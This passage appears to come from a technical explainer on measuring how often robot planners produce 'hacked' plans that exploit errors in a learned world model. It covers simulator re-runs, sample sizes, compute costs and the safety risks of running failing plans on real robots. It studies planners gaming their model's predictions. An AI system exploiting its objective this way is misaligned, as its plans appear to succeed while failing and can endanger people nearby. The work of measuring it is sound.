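
5. If the simulator is fast, repeat the searches with the true dynamics. This takes about 11 million simulator steps for 50 searches. It shows how much a perfect model would improve success overall, but can't identify which individual plans were hacked.

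6. Run the complete system with its normal replanning. This takes only 50 episodes and shows how much the failures of single plans matter in use. It can't show how often those plans were hacked.

Fifty problems are enough for a rough estimate. Tian and colleagues retested ten of their combinations on separate sets of about 50 problems, and all ten fell in the same group as in the full test. But if a planner solves all 50 in the model and every plan also works in reality, its true adversarial rate could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence.

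Executing plans in a simple simulator takes little compute. Jia and colleagues ran 115,200 PushT plans in about eight minutes on ordinary processors, so 1,500 would take a few seconds.

### Executing failing plans on a real robot

On a physical robot, the 1,500 executions in step 2 would take 25 hours at one minute each, including resetting the scene. The 115,200 runs on PushT would take 80 days. Nobody can reset a real scene exactly, so if a plan from round 10 works and one from round 30 fails, a slightly different starting position might be the reason.

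The greater problem is safety, because these tests require the robot to carry out plans that may fail. The model can't screen out the dangerous ones because it predicts that hacked plans will succeed. A planner with an adversarial rate of 52% would give the robot many hacked plans.

A team can reduce the risk by testing in a simulator first, then executing only the final plans on the robot, with replaceable objects and a limit on force. However, a plan that works in the simulator can still fail on the robot, and a limit on force can cause the test to miss a failure, since a gentler push might not tip the box.

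Xu and colleagues ran failing plans on a real arm, but they used only two objects and small samples, and someone had to be able to verify each outcome. A team can accept a dropped cup to learn that a plan was hacked, but for a plan that might injure someone, it can only use a simulator or a stand-in. Neither shows for certain what the plan would have done.
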